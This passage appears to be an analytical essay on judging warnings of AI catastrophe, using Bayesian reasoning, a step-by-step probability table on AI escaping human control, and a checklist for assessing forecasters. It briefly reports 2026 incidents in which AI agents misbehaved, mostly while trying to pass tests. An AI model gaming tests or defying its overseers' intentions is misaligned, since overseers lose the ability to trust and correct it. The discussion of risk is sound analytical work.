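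This argument concerns the false-alarm rate in the Bayesian calculation. If companies would warn about 90% of unreal dangers because warnings help them sell, and would warn about 90% of real dangers too, the likelihood ratio is 1 and their warnings provide no evidence of danger. A listener should then rely on people who have nothing to gain from warning.

The ratio is probably not that low. Kayser-Bril himself notes that tobacco companies spread doubt about the harm they caused and that the nuclear industry always minimised its risks. He sees the AI companies' behaviour as a radically new strategy, but sincere worry explains it at least as well. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) studied how AI companies and governments weaken regulation. The most common arguments they found were that regulation stifles innovation and creates red tape, and that the national interest is at stake. This counts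 against the idea that extinction is the industry's main lobbying argument.

*AI公司频频警告人类末日，真担忧还是另一种炫技？* (2026), from the Chinese site 凤凰网科技, reports a discussion among TechCrunch editors. One pointed out that Jacob Coxon made a professional sacrifice by resigning from Anthropic. Another thought the recent incidents looked more like companies losing control of their models than like polished marketing. A third, Kirsten Korosec, said that researchers could be sincerely worried even though their warnings also serve the companies' commercial interests. Korosec's explanation seems the most likely.

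Defenders add that AI differs from past scares because the people building it are warning about it. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) points out that these people work with unreleased models. They are therefore well placed to report what AI can do, but they have no special insight into how it might cause extinction. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans by 2030*, says that Coxon can testify to what people at OpenAI and Anthropic think, but that some of his other claims are speculative or outside his expertise.

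Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect a selection effect, since people who believe that AI can change the world are more likely to become AI researchers. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, counts at least four earlier occasions since 2023 when people more senior than Coxon gave much the same warning. Those earlier warnings make a sales campaign timed for the share sale less plausible, though they are far from independent.

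### What a correct prediction adds

Some predictions about AI's abilities and misbehaviour have come true. A listener can judge how much this supports a warning of catastrophe by splitting the warning into steps. The table gives invented probabilities for these steps, each conditional on the earlier steps having happened.

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| AI becomes capable of escaping human control | 50% |
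| It seriously defies people's intentions | 40% |
| People fail to stop it | 20% |
| The result is a catastrophe | 25% |

Multiplying these gives a 1% chance of catastrophe. If the first step happens, the total rises to 2%, and if the second happens as well, it rises to 5%. Confirming a step divides the total by the probability the listener had given it, so someone who had given each step 95% should barely change their estimate. The remaining uncertainty is about the last two steps, which have no record.

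The incidents of 2026 don't fully confirm even the second step, because most of the agents were only trying to pass a test. If the incidents raise that step's probability from 40% to 60%, the total probability rises from 1% to 1.5%. The harm AI has done so far is weak evidence about the last two steps. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal notes that extrapolating from deaths caused by AI would probably give a very low risk, but that this estimate would apply to today's technology rather than the future systems people fear.

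A correct prediction can also increase trust in the theory behind it. Suppose a listener assigns a 10% chance to a theory under which the risk of catastrophe is 20%, and a 90% chance to a rival under which it is 0.1%. Their overall estimate of the risk is 2.1%. If AI then misbehaves in a way that was 80% likely under the first theory and 40% likely under the second, the estimate should rise to 3.7%. If the misbehaviour was equally likely under both, the estimate shouldn't change. Some critics of extinction warnings also expect AI to misbehave. Jones, for example, calls the risk of rogue AI attacking critical infrastructure serious.

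Splitting a warning into steps can mislead too. Adding enough steps with moderate probabilities can make any disaster look negligible, just as listing many routes to a disaster can make it look too likely. The probabilities are also very uncertain. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates puts the overall risk of catastrophe at about 1.6% but warns that averages are misleading when estimates span several orders of magnitude. If there is a 90% chance that the true risk is 0.01% and a 10% chance that it is 30%, the average is 3%, although the risk is probably negligible. Anyone deciding on a precaution today should use the 3%, but research that could show which case is true would be very valuable.

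### Reading a new AI warning

- Does it state an event, a severity, a deadline and a probability, and say whether it assumes that nobody acts? Meredith Whitney's municipal bond warning became hard to grade when its 12-month deadline turned into five years.
- Which step does it concern, and how would the speaker know? Coxon's years at OpenAI and Anthropic made him a good witness to what his colleagues believed, but not to whether they were right.
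- Would the speaker have said the same if the danger were unreal? A warning that costs someone a job is better evidence than one that helps sell shares.
- How strong is the evidence for the disaster and, separately, the evidence against it? Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, shows that an estimate of 25% can come from someone with firm evidence on both sides or from someone with almost none.
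- Does it add new evidence? Two of the boldest forecasts of November 2026 both depended on METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic is progressing.
- What else has this person predicted, including the failures? In Denrell and Fang's survey data, the economists who had correctly predicted extreme outcomes were less accurate overall.
- How likely must the danger be to justify the proposed precaution? At Fukushima, a chance of well under 1% of averting the accident would have justified better protection.
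- What evidence would change the listener's mind, and by when? In 1976 American officials kept vaccinating against swine flu partly because they had never decided what would make them stop.
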